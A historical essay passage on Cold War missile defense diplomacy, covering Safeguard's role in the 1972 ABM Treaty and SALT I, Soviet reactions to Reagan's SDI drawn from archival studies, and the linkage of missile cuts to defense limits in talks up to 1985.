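In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed an agreement on missile defense alone, which Kosygin had refused at Glassboro. Several American officials wanted to accept, arguing that if defenses were strictly limited, neither side would need extra missiles to get through them. Nixon and Kissinger refused. *Nixon and Arms Control* (Garrity and Mahan), which draws on Nixon's secret White House recordings, describes Safeguard as the leverage Nixon and Kissinger thought they needed to halt the Soviet missile buildup. The Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly, while the American total stayed the same.

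Kissinger negotiated secretly with Dobrynin, without telling the secretary of state or the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith. On January 9, 1971, he offered an agreement limiting missile defenses if the Soviet Union would start no new silos for long-range missiles until the two sides had agreed on formal limits for offensive weapons. By February 10 Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo accepted the idea in principle, though it still preferred a deal on defenses alone. Until late April, he kept insisting that the two sides settle defenses first.

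On May 20 the two governments announced that they would concentrate on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The United States had given up its demand for one comprehensive agreement, and the Soviet Union its demand for a deal on defenses alone.

The negotiators took another year to agree on the number of sites. In April 1972, on a flight back from a joint ski trip to Lapland, an American negotiator and two Soviet ones worked out the core of the deal, which would let each side defend its capital and one missile field. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, along with a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The two agreements became known as SALT I.

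| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense sites | 2, then 1 from 1974 | 2, then 1 from 1974 |
| Interceptors | 200, then 100 from 1974 | 200, then 100 from 1974 |
| Silos for long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 or 1,618 |
| Missile launch tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

The offensive figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, which lists 1,618 Soviet silos. The same organization's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019) lists 1,607.

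Each defense site could have 100 interceptors on 100 launchers within a radius of 150 kilometers, and a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. Another 15 launchers could stand at test ranges, according to the Army historian Sharon Watkins Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*. Neither country could defend its whole territory, or develop, test or deploy missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty also limited large radars, because they take years to build and a country that already had them could expand its defenses quickly. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, as the United States did in 2002.

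The negotiators argued for months about technologies that didn't exist yet. Smith wanted to cover every conceivable means of stopping a missile, including lasers. The Soviet negotiator Aleksander Shchukin objected that "prohibiting something unknown" would leave both sides unsure what they had signed. They compromised in early 1972 with a statement attached to the treaty, under which the two governments would first discuss how to limit any defenses "based on other physical principles" that either side created. Nixon was happy to restrict future systems but told his delegation not to go into detail, because he wanted to continue American research on ground-based lasers.

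The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Congress would not pay for a site at Washington, and the Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field, so in 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol limiting each country to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress shut down in 1975 and 1976.

### Did Safeguard buy the treaty?

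Cooper's case is that Soviet leaders refused even to discuss limits on defenses in 1967 but signed a treaty less than five years later, after the United States had begun building defenses and better missiles. In September 1972, after a visit to the North Dakota site, Deputy Defense Secretary Kenneth Rush similarly called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreements, though he had an obvious interest in justifying the spending. Cooper also quotes the former congressional analyst Amy Woolf, who objects that correlation is not causation and that Soviet leaders had their own reasons to negotiate, such as budgets, limited technology and domestic politics.

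It helps to ask separately why the Soviet Union accepted limits on defenses and why it accepted limits on offensive missiles.

Soviet leaders seem to have wanted the limits on defenses. By the spring of 1970 they were ready to accept a limit of one defensive site each, and by December they were asking for a treaty limited to defenses. They had also lost some faith in their own system. CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognized that a determined attacker could overwhelm the defenses or exhaust the interceptors.

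But doubts about the Moscow system don't explain why the Soviets were so keen to restrict the American one. Kissinger noted in January 1970 that Soviet delegates were worried about Safeguard in particular. Gray's point that Soviet planners were almost ten years behind may also help explain it. Safeguard probably strengthened an existing Soviet interest in limits. Most of the record comes from American files, so nobody can say by how much without better evidence from the Soviet side.

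The case that Safeguard gave the United States leverage is stronger for offensive missiles. Soviet negotiators had resisted linking limits on offensive missiles to limits on missile defenses, but gave way after Nixon and Kissinger refused to sign an agreement that didn't cover both. Safeguard was one of several pressures on them. Kissinger was also prepared to hold up separate talks on the status of Berlin, where the Soviet Union badly wanted an agreement, and he hoped the American opening to China would worry Soviet leaders further.

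The concession was modest. The freeze on silos stopped a buildup that was under way, which was a gain for the United States. But according to Burr, the limit of 62 submarines matched the size of the fleet the Soviet Union had already wanted.

The United States could expect to get little in return for Safeguard, because the program was in poor shape. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides told him that, on fairly conservative assumptions, a four-site system would save "only about 10 Minutemen" from the worst attack that planners foresaw for 1979. They also warned that Congress might cancel the program. That August, Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He kept them because he had already asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on the Soviets.

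Why Soviet leaders made any concessions is less obvious, since the Senate had publicly come close to rejecting Safeguard. They may have reasoned that Congress could later reverse any cuts, while a treaty would bind future presidents. They may also have feared Safeguard itself less than the larger system it could become. Their late 1971 proposal to explicitly ban nationwide defenses is consistent with that fear.

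Weak support in Congress helps explain why Nixon settled. By 1971 he could no longer get the system he had wanted in 1969, so he gave up very little by trading it away. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty also served Americans with different aims, whether they wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an advantage over the Soviet Union.

### The weapon that stayed out of the deal

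The advantage Nixon and Kissinger had in mind was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Johnson had authorized the program in 1965, and officials justified it partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses with extra warheads.

MIRVs also make striking first more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 50 missiles. If every missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve.

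In 1969 Gerard Smith proposed to "stop where we are" by freezing the number of missiles and banning both MIRVs and further missile defenses. He warned that if some weapons were left out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to propose this to the Soviets. Under pressure from Congress, the White House offered a MIRV ban in April 1970, but Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed it to fail. It would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required inspections on Soviet soil, which Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse.

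The United States was close to finishing its tests by then and the Soviet Union had not started, so only the United States could have produced a weapon it knew would work. The Soviet reply, which favored the Soviet Union, would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, with no inspections.

The bargaining over Safeguard made a MIRV ban harder to reach. Without missile defenses on either side, the main public argument for MIRVs would disappear. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in July 1970 that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets kept a system around Moscow. A year later the chief Soviet negotiator sounded out the Americans about a complete ban on missile defenses, and Smith wanted to propose one at once. Nixon refused, saying it would endanger the understanding of May 20. He passed up a chance for stricter limits, partly to protect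 a deal that would keep some defenses.

The American lead in MIRVs did not last. In 1972 American officials counted about 5,900 warheads on their own long-range missiles and 3,700 on Soviet ones, and Kissinger assured senators that the lead would hold for the life of the Interim Agreement. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger and could carry more. In March 1973 Kissinger told a colleague that even equal numbers would make it "a first strike world again". The next year he privately considered giving up a new bomber or a new submarine program in return for Soviet limits. In November 1974 Brezhnev agreed to a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs on each side, but this was high enough to leave the problem largely in place, and those talks then stalled too.

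Bargaining chips were not solely to blame for this. Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs for their own sake, and Soviet negotiators did not raise the subject in the first exploratory talks. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's freeze. Still, Safeguard looks unusual among the programs of its time. As The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* pointed out in 1982, supporters called almost every strategic weapon of the SALT decade a bargaining chip at some point, and the Pentagon deployed nearly all of them in quantity, with missile defense the one significant exception.

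### When a chip can work

The difference between Safeguard and MIRVs suggests what a successful bargaining chip needs, and a simple inequality shows how the requirements fit together. Let $V$ be what a program is worth to its owner, including any harm that a limit would do to the owner's other programs. Let $H$ be the harm the rival expects from the program, and $C$ the cost of the rival's cheapest way to offset it. The rival will pay no more than the smaller of $H$ and $C$, and less than that if it isn't sure the owner will keep the bargain. If $r$ is its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the limit will hold, a trade is possible only when

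$$V < r \times \min(H, C).$$

A program can work as a bargaining chip only if its owner is willing to give it up and can do so without crippling something else. The rival must also want it gone, have no cheap countermeasure, and be able to verify that it is gone.

| Requirement | Safeguard | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| The owner will trade it | Not in 1969, mostly yes by 1971 | Not while the United States was ahead |
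| The rival wants it gone | Yes | Probably |
| The rival can't offset it cheaply | Doubtful for a few sites, likelier for a nationwide system | Partly: the Soviet Union had its own by 1974 |
| The owner can give it up separately | Mostly, with extra rules for radars and anti-aircraft missiles | Hard, because MIRVs were going onto the main American missiles |
| The rival can check the limit | Yes, because sites and large radars are hard to hide | Only before testing is complete |

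Safeguard was weakest against countermeasures. In 1969, Gerard Smith's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency forecast that 400 large Soviet missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) could send 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman fields, which a few hundred American interceptors would defend. That may be another reason the Soviet Union didn't make larger concessions to limit Safeguard.

The inequality leaves out the chance that a legislature will end the program anyway. Suppose $V$ is 20, the smaller of $H$ and $C$ is 60, and $r$ is 0.9. If the program is certain to survive without a deal, the owner will accept any concession worth more than 20, and the rival will offer up to 54. If the program has only an even chance of surviving, these limits halve to 10 and 27. A trade is still possible, but the owner gets less for it. The upper limit depends on the rival's estimate of the program's chances, which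 gave Nixon a good reason to suppress reports that his own administration doubted Safeguard.

Timing also affects whether a rival can check a limit. American satellites and radars could have spotted Soviet flight tests of MIRVs, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody could count its warheads without opening it. A ban was therefore practical only if both governments agreed to it before either had tested enough to have a working weapon. The United States finished its tests in the summer of 1970, less than a year after the talks opened. After that, an American president who gave up MIRVs would have had trouble proving it.

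## Threat perception: how Soviet leaders read the Strategic Defense Initiative

Historians reconstruct Soviet reactions to Safeguard mostly from American files. For SDI they also have Soviet papers, so they can compare what people in Moscow said about Reagan's announcement with what they did about it. Politicians, officers, scientists and weapons designers reacted quite differently from one another.

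### What Reagan proposed

In the *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), Reagan ordered a long-term research program on stopping Soviet missiles before they reached American or allied soil, but he did not say how this would be done. He warned that the work might last beyond the end of the century and promised to respect the ABM Treaty. "We seek neither military superiority nor political advantage," he said, but he admitted that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. He was proposing that combination, because he had also promised in the speech to go on modernizing American strategic forces.

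SDI was meant to attack missiles throughout their flight. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and during this boost phase it is hot, easy to see and still carrying all its warheads. The warheads then coast through space for about twenty minutes, perhaps among decoys, and fall back through the atmosphere in the last minute or so. Safeguard's interceptors worked toward the end of the flight, but reaching missiles in the boost phase meant putting weapons or mirrors in space.

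Several leaky layers can add up to a tight shield, at least on paper. If each of three layers stops 80 percent of what reaches it, then of 1,000 warheads 200 get past the first, 40 past the second and 8 past the third. (This assumes that whatever defeats one layer doesn't also weaken the next, which an attacker would try hard to arrange.)

Nobody had a working version of any weapon proposed for the orbital layer. The proposals included small homing interceptors and directed-energy weapons, which would destroy a missile with a beam of light or particles. The most exotic was the X-ray laser, which would turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into a beam.

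### The Kataev papers

The best Soviet evidence comes from Vitalii Kataev, the defense industry adviser. Kataev spent fourteen years designing missiles at a bureau in Dnepropetrovsk before joining the Central Committee staff in 1974. He also belonged to the "Five", a working group that prepared Soviet arms control positions and drew its members from the main military, diplomatic, intelligence and party bodies. The Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired his papers in 2002, a year after his death. The twenty boxes hold resolutions, negotiating directives, technical tables and handwritten diaries, according to the *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007).

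In his 2017 study, Podvig used these papers to date each Soviet program described as a response to SDI and to find out who had proposed it and what became of it. He also drew on memoirs and interviews with former designers and officials. Because Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, he judged each program's size mainly by what its builders flight-tested or deployed.

Kataev's collection consists of papers that reached one official in one department, so it is probably better evidence about the defense industry than about what Andropov or the General Staff privately feared. Some of Podvig's conclusions also rest on an absence of evidence. For instance, he found that none of the Military Industrial Commission's meetings in the third quarter of 1983, about twenty in all, dealt with the American initiative. This is good evidence about the commission, which oversaw weapons production, but much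 weaker evidence about anyone else. His claim that designers welcomed SDI relies partly on what two of them told him in 2002, almost twenty years later.

### A loud accusation and a quiet bureaucracy

Andropov responded to Reagan's speech four days later, on March 27, 1983, in the party newspaper *Pravda*. He granted that laymen might find the plan attractive, but called it "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". Gorbachev made a similar accusation two years later, saying that the Americans "advertise a space shield but are forging a space sword".

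*Soviet Views on SDI* (FitzGerald, 1987) tries to determine how much of the Soviet criticism of SDI was sincere. It uses only major publications meant for Soviet readers, on the theory that a government can't systematically deceive the officers who have to carry out its plans. Soviet writers repeatedly charged that SDI was a search for "military superiority", even though Reagan had explicitly denied seeking it. Since a 1977 speech by Brezhnev, they had used this phrase to mean the ability to strike first and suffer only weakened retaliation.

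FitzGerald concedes that Soviet writers made many of the same charges against any American military initiative. They also denied that their country had developed, or planned to develop, offensive space weapons, although Soviet designers had been working since 1976 on a laser to attack satellites from orbit. Writing for a domestic audience therefore did not guarantee candor, and the public campaign is better evidence of Soviet doctrine than of how alarmed the Soviets were.

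Podvig found no sign that the Soviet military or defense industry specifically assessed SDI's effect on Soviet forces when making plans before about 1985. This isn't very surprising, since SDI had no office or budget until 1984.

On November 13, 1984, the United States conducted its second test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a similar missile for the MiG-31 fighter. Its sponsors used the older argument that the Soviet Union needed whatever the Americans had, and didn't present the missile as an answer to SDI. This suggests that citing SDI was not yet the most persuasive way to request money.

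### The scientists' verdict and the industry's program

Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Soviet Military Industrial Commission set up a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives under the plasma physicist Evgeny Velikhov to study SDI. The group concluded that prototypes of directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000. It could draw on experience from a large Soviet program to build missile defense lasers, which had ended in 1978 because the lasers couldn't destroy warheads. Velikhov and other scientists also ran a separate, public study group whose conclusions were probably very similar.

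This skepticism did not stop the defense industry. The internal reports expressed doubt that beam weapons would work soon but still recommended more research on them, and Podvig thinks this may have helped the industry make its case. Some political and military leaders feared that missile defenses on either side would make the nuclear balance less stable. According to Podvig, that concern played essentially no part in the choice of weapons programs, because the people who made it didn't normally consider stability.

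On July 15, 1985, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved the industry's plan. Its stated purpose was to create "a technical and technological base" by 1995, in case the country needed a multi-layered missile defense. It contained no decision to deploy one. The plan had two halves, each under its own ministry:

- **D-20**, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered defenses on the ground. Its center was the existing program to modernize the missile defense of Moscow. It also included Sambo, a system that would use metal rods to break up warheads just above a missile silo.
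- **SK-1000**, under the Ministry of General Machine Building, which built missiles and spacecraft, covered defenses in space and weapons against satellites. It also took in nearly every rocket and satellite program in the country, including the Mir space station.

The ministry listed Mir under the anti-SDI program, although the space station was plainly not a response to SDI. Podvig explains that the ministry expected steadier funding for anything it could list there. The timing also helped, since Washington was openly debating whether to stop observing the SALT II limits on offensive missiles, and many in Moscow thought arms control was collapsing anyway.

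The table separates what SDI may have caused from what it helped the ministries to fund.

| Soviet program | Origin | Likely effect of SDI |
|---|---|---|
| New missile defenses for Moscow (A-135, A-235) | Approved in 1978 | Small: both were already under way |
| Energiya rocket and Buran shuttle | 1970s | Mostly a new label |
| S-550, a movable defense for important sites | Grew out of a project from the early 1960s | Revived or strengthened it |
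| Skif, a laser in orbit to attack satellites | 1976 | Made it easier to fund and rush |
| Kontakt, an anti-satellite missile on a fighter | 1984 | Little or none: it copied an American weapon outside SDI |
| Kamin, mines in orbit | New in 1985 | Probably a real cause |
| Naryad-V, ground-launched interceptors for satellites | New in 1985, using an older concept | Probably a real cause |

Even the last two projects might have been started eventually without SDI, because Soviet designers had worked on anti-satellite weapons since long before 1983. But both were new and belonged to a package aimed partly at the satellites of an American missile defense, so they are more likely than anything else on the list to have been responses to SDI.

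The officials who briefed Gorbachev before Reykjavik in October 1986 still relied on Velikhov's commission. In a background paper that appears in Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, they put the Soviet Union roughly level with the United States in ground-based defenses and four to five years behind in space-based ones, a gap they blamed on weaker optics, computers and other components. They didn't expect either side to deploy a full defense in space until after 2010, and they admitted that their information on some American weapons might be "somewhat exaggerated".

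Soviet officials were alarmed in 1985 and 1986 even though they had a fairly sober view of when any shield would exist. They didn't make much use of that view. Holloway notes that the briefing papers contain little technical criticism of SDI, and Kataev later regretted that Soviet specialists had paid too little attention to American physicists' detailed public criticism of the program.

### The story of Skif

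The history of Skif, a laser project that designers started in 1976, shows how SDI's influence came and went. By 1984 Skif had produced no hardware because nobody had a laser suitable for space.

That August, the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration spacecraft. It would carry a laser of about one megawatt that had been developed for an aircraft and could not have attacked a satellite. The government approved the new plan in December. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI prompted the plan. It more likely came about because the Energiya rocket, which could lift the spacecraft, was nearing its first launch. However, the American program probably made it easier to lobby for the spacecraft.

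The decisions of July 1985 show SDI's influence more clearly. They called for a launch in 1986, earlier than the designers had planned, even though the spacecraft would be little more than a mockup. A launch would help justify the rest of the program by showing that Soviet industry could build large military systems in space.

By the fall of 1986 the designers had largely finished a spacecraft that was more capable than a mockup. It was 37 meters long, weighed about 80 tons, and carried a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, targets to release and track, and an exhaust system for a future gas laser. The launch had slipped to the following spring.

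By then Gorbachev was trying to persuade the Americans to keep weapons tests out of space. In February 1987 a state commission cancelled the tracking experiment, the exhaust test and everything else that might look like a weapons trial. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On May 15 the rocket worked, but a guidance fault kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and it fell into the South Pacific.

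Podvig suspects that the failure spared Soviet diplomats a serious embarrassment. Work on the next spacecraft had stopped by September. Nobody formally cancelled it, because Soviet projects that lost their political backing normally just stopped getting resources.

The Soviet Skif project began seven years before Reagan's SDI speech, and the laser it needed never existed. But an American analyst who saw only the rush of work in 1985 and 1986 could easily have mistaken Skif for a weapon built in response to SDI.

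### Cheap countermeasures

Two days after the Reykjavik summit ended, the Politburo asked the military and industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American missile defense, especially its space-based part. In July 1987, officials presented the Defense Council with two resulting programs, both of which included some earlier projects. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help missiles get through a defense, and Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") would destroy the satellites on which the defense depended.

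The missile improvements were fairly simple in principle. Faster-burning engines would shorten the boost phase. Heat-absorbing material and a spinning missile body would keep a laser from burning through one spot. New decoys and gliding warheads would confuse the later layers. Engineers also studied a modified heavy missile with eight second stages, so that early in the flight orbiting weapons would face eight targets instead of one.

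The Soviets expected attacking satellites to be cheap. Podvig reports an estimate that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates the difference a little, since that budget presumably included launchers and satellites the country wanted anyway, and the estimate leaves out the missile improvements. Podvig (2013), an earlier summary, puts the cost of technical countermeasures more broadly at no more than 5 percent of the Soviet version of SDI. Even if these estimates were several times too low, the countermeasures would still be cheap compared with the programs.

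By the reasoning applied to Safeguard, a countermeasure this cheap also limits what Soviet leaders would have paid to have SDI stopped.

The National Security Archive (2006) notes in its Reykjavik collection that, by 1987, scientists had already told Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile defense easily and cheaply. The specific projects that the leadership received that year were more useful. They mostly used proven technology and came from the same ministries that had earlier pushed for a Soviet SDI. Soviet leaders probably found it easier to believe that countermeasures would work when the people who would have to build them said so.

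The plan for the Protivodeystviye measures reassured Soviet leaders, who had earlier been alarmed by SDI when it too was only a plan. The Soviet Union never put the measures into service. Planners meant them for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles wasn't due until about the mid-1990s.

The dates fit Podvig's account reasonably well, but Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to SDI in early 1987, months before the Defense Council saw the finished programs. Planners had already assessed the main countermeasures in a memo that January, so Soviet leaders may have been confident in them before the programs were finished. Or Gorbachev may have decided to go ahead for other reasons and found the estimates useful afterwards.

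### Fear of weapons that strike from space

Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that many Soviet officials saw SDI as a new kind of offensive weapon as well as a defense. They usually spoke of "space-strike weapons", a term the Soviet military had coined to include devices in orbit that could hit targets on the ground.

The idea that a missile-defense laser could attack targets on the ground had some basis in physics. Westwick gives the example of a 25-megawatt laser that puts a kilojoule of energy on each square centimeter of a rising missile. It might deliver similar energy to the ground, enough to set things on fire or kill people. If no energy were lost, the laser could cover 2.5 square meters a second at that level. It could not flatten a city, but it could start fires that spread. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated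 that a Soviet laser system good enough for missile defense could burn American cities within minutes per city.

A beam weapon would strike almost instantly, leaving no time to alert anyone or launch missiles. Savranskaya (2025), in *Review Essay 124*, describes Soviet leaders who remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941 and saw in SDI the possibility of a "blitzkrieg from space". If a microwave beam disabled the electronics in Moscow, a Soviet leader might find it hard to justify destroying New York with nuclear weapons in response.

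In a June 1985 letter to Reagan, Gorbachev asked what difference it made whether missiles or lasers carried out a disarming strike. He added that governments judge a weapon "by its capabilities, but not by public statements regarding its mission". Reagan answered that the United States did not intend to use its defenses to gain an advantage, but Gorbachev had already said he couldn't accept that kind of assurance.

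Some American officials thought the Soviet worry about attacks from space had some basis. Secretary of State George Shultz suggested negotiating limits on space-strike weapons while keeping SDI itself. In March 1986, physicists from a National Academy of Sciences committee told his department that they thought lasers would be poor at starting fires and useless against missile silos, though they might damage parked aircraft or blind people over wide areas. Since nuclear weapons would do more harm, the physicists saw no need to pursue Shultz's distinction between space-strike weapons and SDI. Reagan made a similar argument to Gorbachev at Reykjavik, saying that no weapon was more effective than a ballistic missile.

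This looks like a missed opportunity. If the Americans really had no use for such weapons, they would have given up little by promising not to build them. But the same laser could in principle hit a missile or a city, so the promise would have been hard to verify without restricting the shield too.

It is hard to tell whether the fear was genuine, because much of Westwick's evidence consists of letters, speeches and remarks to foreigners, which Soviet officials had reason to slant. Internal papers help a little. The 1986 briefing paper that Holloway published treats "Space-based Strike Systems" as a standard category of weapon, and Savranskaya cites a Politburo record from May 1987 that uses similar language, so the term was not just for foreign audiences.

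Soviet engineers were also working on weapons for striking the earth from orbit, which probably made it easier for them to believe that the United States, with its better lasers and computers, was building them too. SK-1000 included studies of such weapons, and according to Westwick, a Soviet design bureau had drawn up a space station for the purpose.

Soviet leaders sometimes suspected that they were overreacting to SDI. In March 1986, Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space science institute, later remarked that if the Americans had oversold SDI, "we Russians overbought it".

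### Did SDI strain the Soviet economy?

Podvig found no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially to the Soviet military burden. This weighs against the popular argument that SDI helped end the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into a technological race it couldn't afford.

He argues mostly by going through the projects one by one. The expensive ones, such as the Moscow missile defense and the Energiya rocket, predated SDI and would have cost money without it. Most of the others never got beyond research on paper, and those that did were among the cheapest. Officials in Kataev's circle also didn't talk much about moving resources to the civilian economy until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions on SDI.

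There is some tension in this account, because Podvig also describes the defense industry using SDI to win more funding, and rushing an 80-ton spacecraft must have cost something. Nobody can calculate the extra spending without reliable cost data. His finding is best read as a claim that the increase was too small to matter much in an already enormous military budget, which seems well supported.

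Soviet leaders may have feared a burden that SDI had not yet imposed. According to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, quoted by Holloway, Gorbachev warned the Politburo a few days before Reykjavik about being drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength". He said the Soviet Union would lose because the race was already at the limit of what it could manage. Savranskaya likewise thinks Gorbachev feared SDI partly because he knew how weak Soviet computer technology was.

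This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's 2013 claim that cost was very far down the leadership's list of concerns at the time of the summit, but Gorbachev was speaking of the arms race as a whole. An American assessment in the files of Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, at the Reagan Library, called SDI "only one factor" in Gorbachev's economic worries. It suggested that stealth aircraft and new conventional weapons might trouble Soviet leaders more, because the Soviet Union would always be behind if it tried to match them.

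Soviet leaders also told one another that the strategy would fail. In a Soviet record from after Reykjavik, published by the National Security Archive, the speaker lists the American hope of exhausting the Soviet Union economically among Washington's mistakes. That may have been bravado. The evidence is consistent with Soviet leaders worrying about the cost of an open-ended arms race but spending fairly little on this part of it.

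### Who gained, and why the fear faded

Reagan's announcement first benefited Soviet weapons designers and ministries, the people in Moscow he would least have wanted to help. In 1985 they had a detailed program ready, while the officials who doubted the wisdom of missile defense had no alternative to offer. Podvig argues that SDI mostly emboldened those who gained from continuing the arms race.

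In 1987, NPO Mashinostroyeniya was the only Soviet missile bureau without a long-range missile in development. That February it won approval for Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead that it presented as a way around SDI. SDI gave the bureau a reason to propose a new missile, although SDI's American supporters had predicted that a shield would discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles.

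Podvig suggests that Gorbachev wanted limits on SDI partly to restrain his own defense industry, which was telling him that cuts were impossible while the American program continued. But a leader who simply feared SDI would have asked for the same limits, so the request alone can't establish this motive. The fate of Skif does at least show that by 1987 Gorbachev was willing to hold back a Soviet weapon for the sake of an agreement.

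The industry's advantage did not last. The revived arms talks gave the industry's opponents an alternative to defend. The Foreign Ministry set up a council of scientists who could challenge the military's technical arguments, and Gorbachev replaced much of the Defense Ministry's leadership in 1987. These changes happened at about the same time as the countermeasure studies, so it's hard to say how much each contributed to the calmer view of SDI.

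Westwick doubts that the fear ended in 1987. He points out that Soviet officials kept objecting to SDI in the talks on long-range weapons until 1989, and that Gorbachev was still warning about orbiting weapons that could hit the earth at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Podvig and Westwick may be describing two different fears. The first was that a shield would blunt Soviet retaliation, and Soviet leaders could ease it with decoys and better missiles. The second was that lasers in orbit could strike Soviet cities, which decoys could not prevent. Anti-satellite weapons might have helped, but only if they fired first or survived the opening minutes of an attack.

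The second fear seems to have eased when the American program changed. By 1989 it was clear that beam weapons were a long way off, and SDI's managers were turning to Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that couldn't attack anything on the ground.

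## Linkage: missile cuts and missile defense in the talks of 1985 to 1991

Soviet fears about SDI affected the arms talks mainly through linkage, the practice of making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Until 1989, Soviet negotiators would not agree to cut long-range missiles unless the United States accepted limits on missile defense. They applied the same condition to intermediate-range missiles at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 and dropped it four months later.

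Moscow had a military reason to tie cuts in long-range missiles to limits on missile defense, since a smaller force is easier for a shield to stop. That reason didn't apply to Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which couldn't reach the American mainland, so scrapping them would not have made an American shield any more effective. Moscow was holding back a deal on those missiles to get limits on missile defense.

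That kind of linkage is a gamble that the other side would rather make the extra concession than lose the whole deal. Suppose a treaty on intermediate-range missiles is worth 10 to each side, and limits on SDI are worth another 30 to Moscow. If Washington would lose only 5 from the limits, Moscow gains by insisting on both or nothing. Washington accepts because it still gains 5 overall, and Moscow gets 40 instead of 10. But if Washington would lose 25 from the limits, it refuses, and Moscow loses the 10 it could have had.

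### The walkout and the return

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles, chiefly the SS-20. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, write that Reagan meant this "zero option" sincerely, while the Pentagon saw it as public relations. Soviet leaders rejected it as one-sided. When the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks.

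SDI had little to do with the Soviet walkout, but people disagree about whether it helped bring the Soviets back a year later. In talking points written two days after Reykjavik, National Security Council staff credited SDI with having "brought the Soviets back to the negotiating table" and called it the "necessary lever" for deep cuts, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Podvig cites the memoirs of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, for a similar claim about the return. The main evidence for this claim is that Moscow insisted on discussing space weapons.

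Podvig, by contrast, argues that Soviet officials insisted on talks about space weapons because they thought any missile cuts required limits on defenses, and that SDI in particular didn't much concern them yet. In July 1984 the Soviet government proposed talks on banning weapons in space. Washington agreed to talk but wanted to add offensive missiles, and Moscow refused. Reagan repeated the broader offer at the United Nations in September, and in November the two governments agreed to negotiate on space weapons, long-range weapons and intermediate-range missiles in parallel. Podvig reasons that if stopping SDI had been the main Soviet goal, Moscow would have offered something new on missiles in exchange, but its positions were still essentially those of 1983.

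This is good evidence that the Soviets had made no concessions because of SDI by the end of 1984. It is weaker evidence about why they came back, because a government can resume talks hoping to stop a program without yet offering anything in return. But the Soviets also had other reasons to return, since the walkout had failed to keep the American missiles out of Europe and staying away gave them no say over those missiles.

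### Half of what?

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and later that year he proposed that both countries cut their nuclear arsenals by 50 percent if the United States abandoned SDI. The cuts would have been less equal than the percentage suggests because the original proposal, as Gorbachev recalled at Reykjavik, covered all weapons that could reach the other side's territory. It would have counted American missiles and aircraft based near the Soviet Union but not Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe.

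Reagan's advisers could not agree on what to do with SDI. According to Hunt and Reynolds, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and CIA Director William Casey insisted that it was not negotiable, while Shultz wanted to keep it as a possible bargaining chip. Reagan was reluctant to settle the argument. The infighting kept the Americans from drafting a joint statement before the leaders' first summit, in Geneva that November, and Soviet officials began to suspect that the Americans weren't serious about the meeting.

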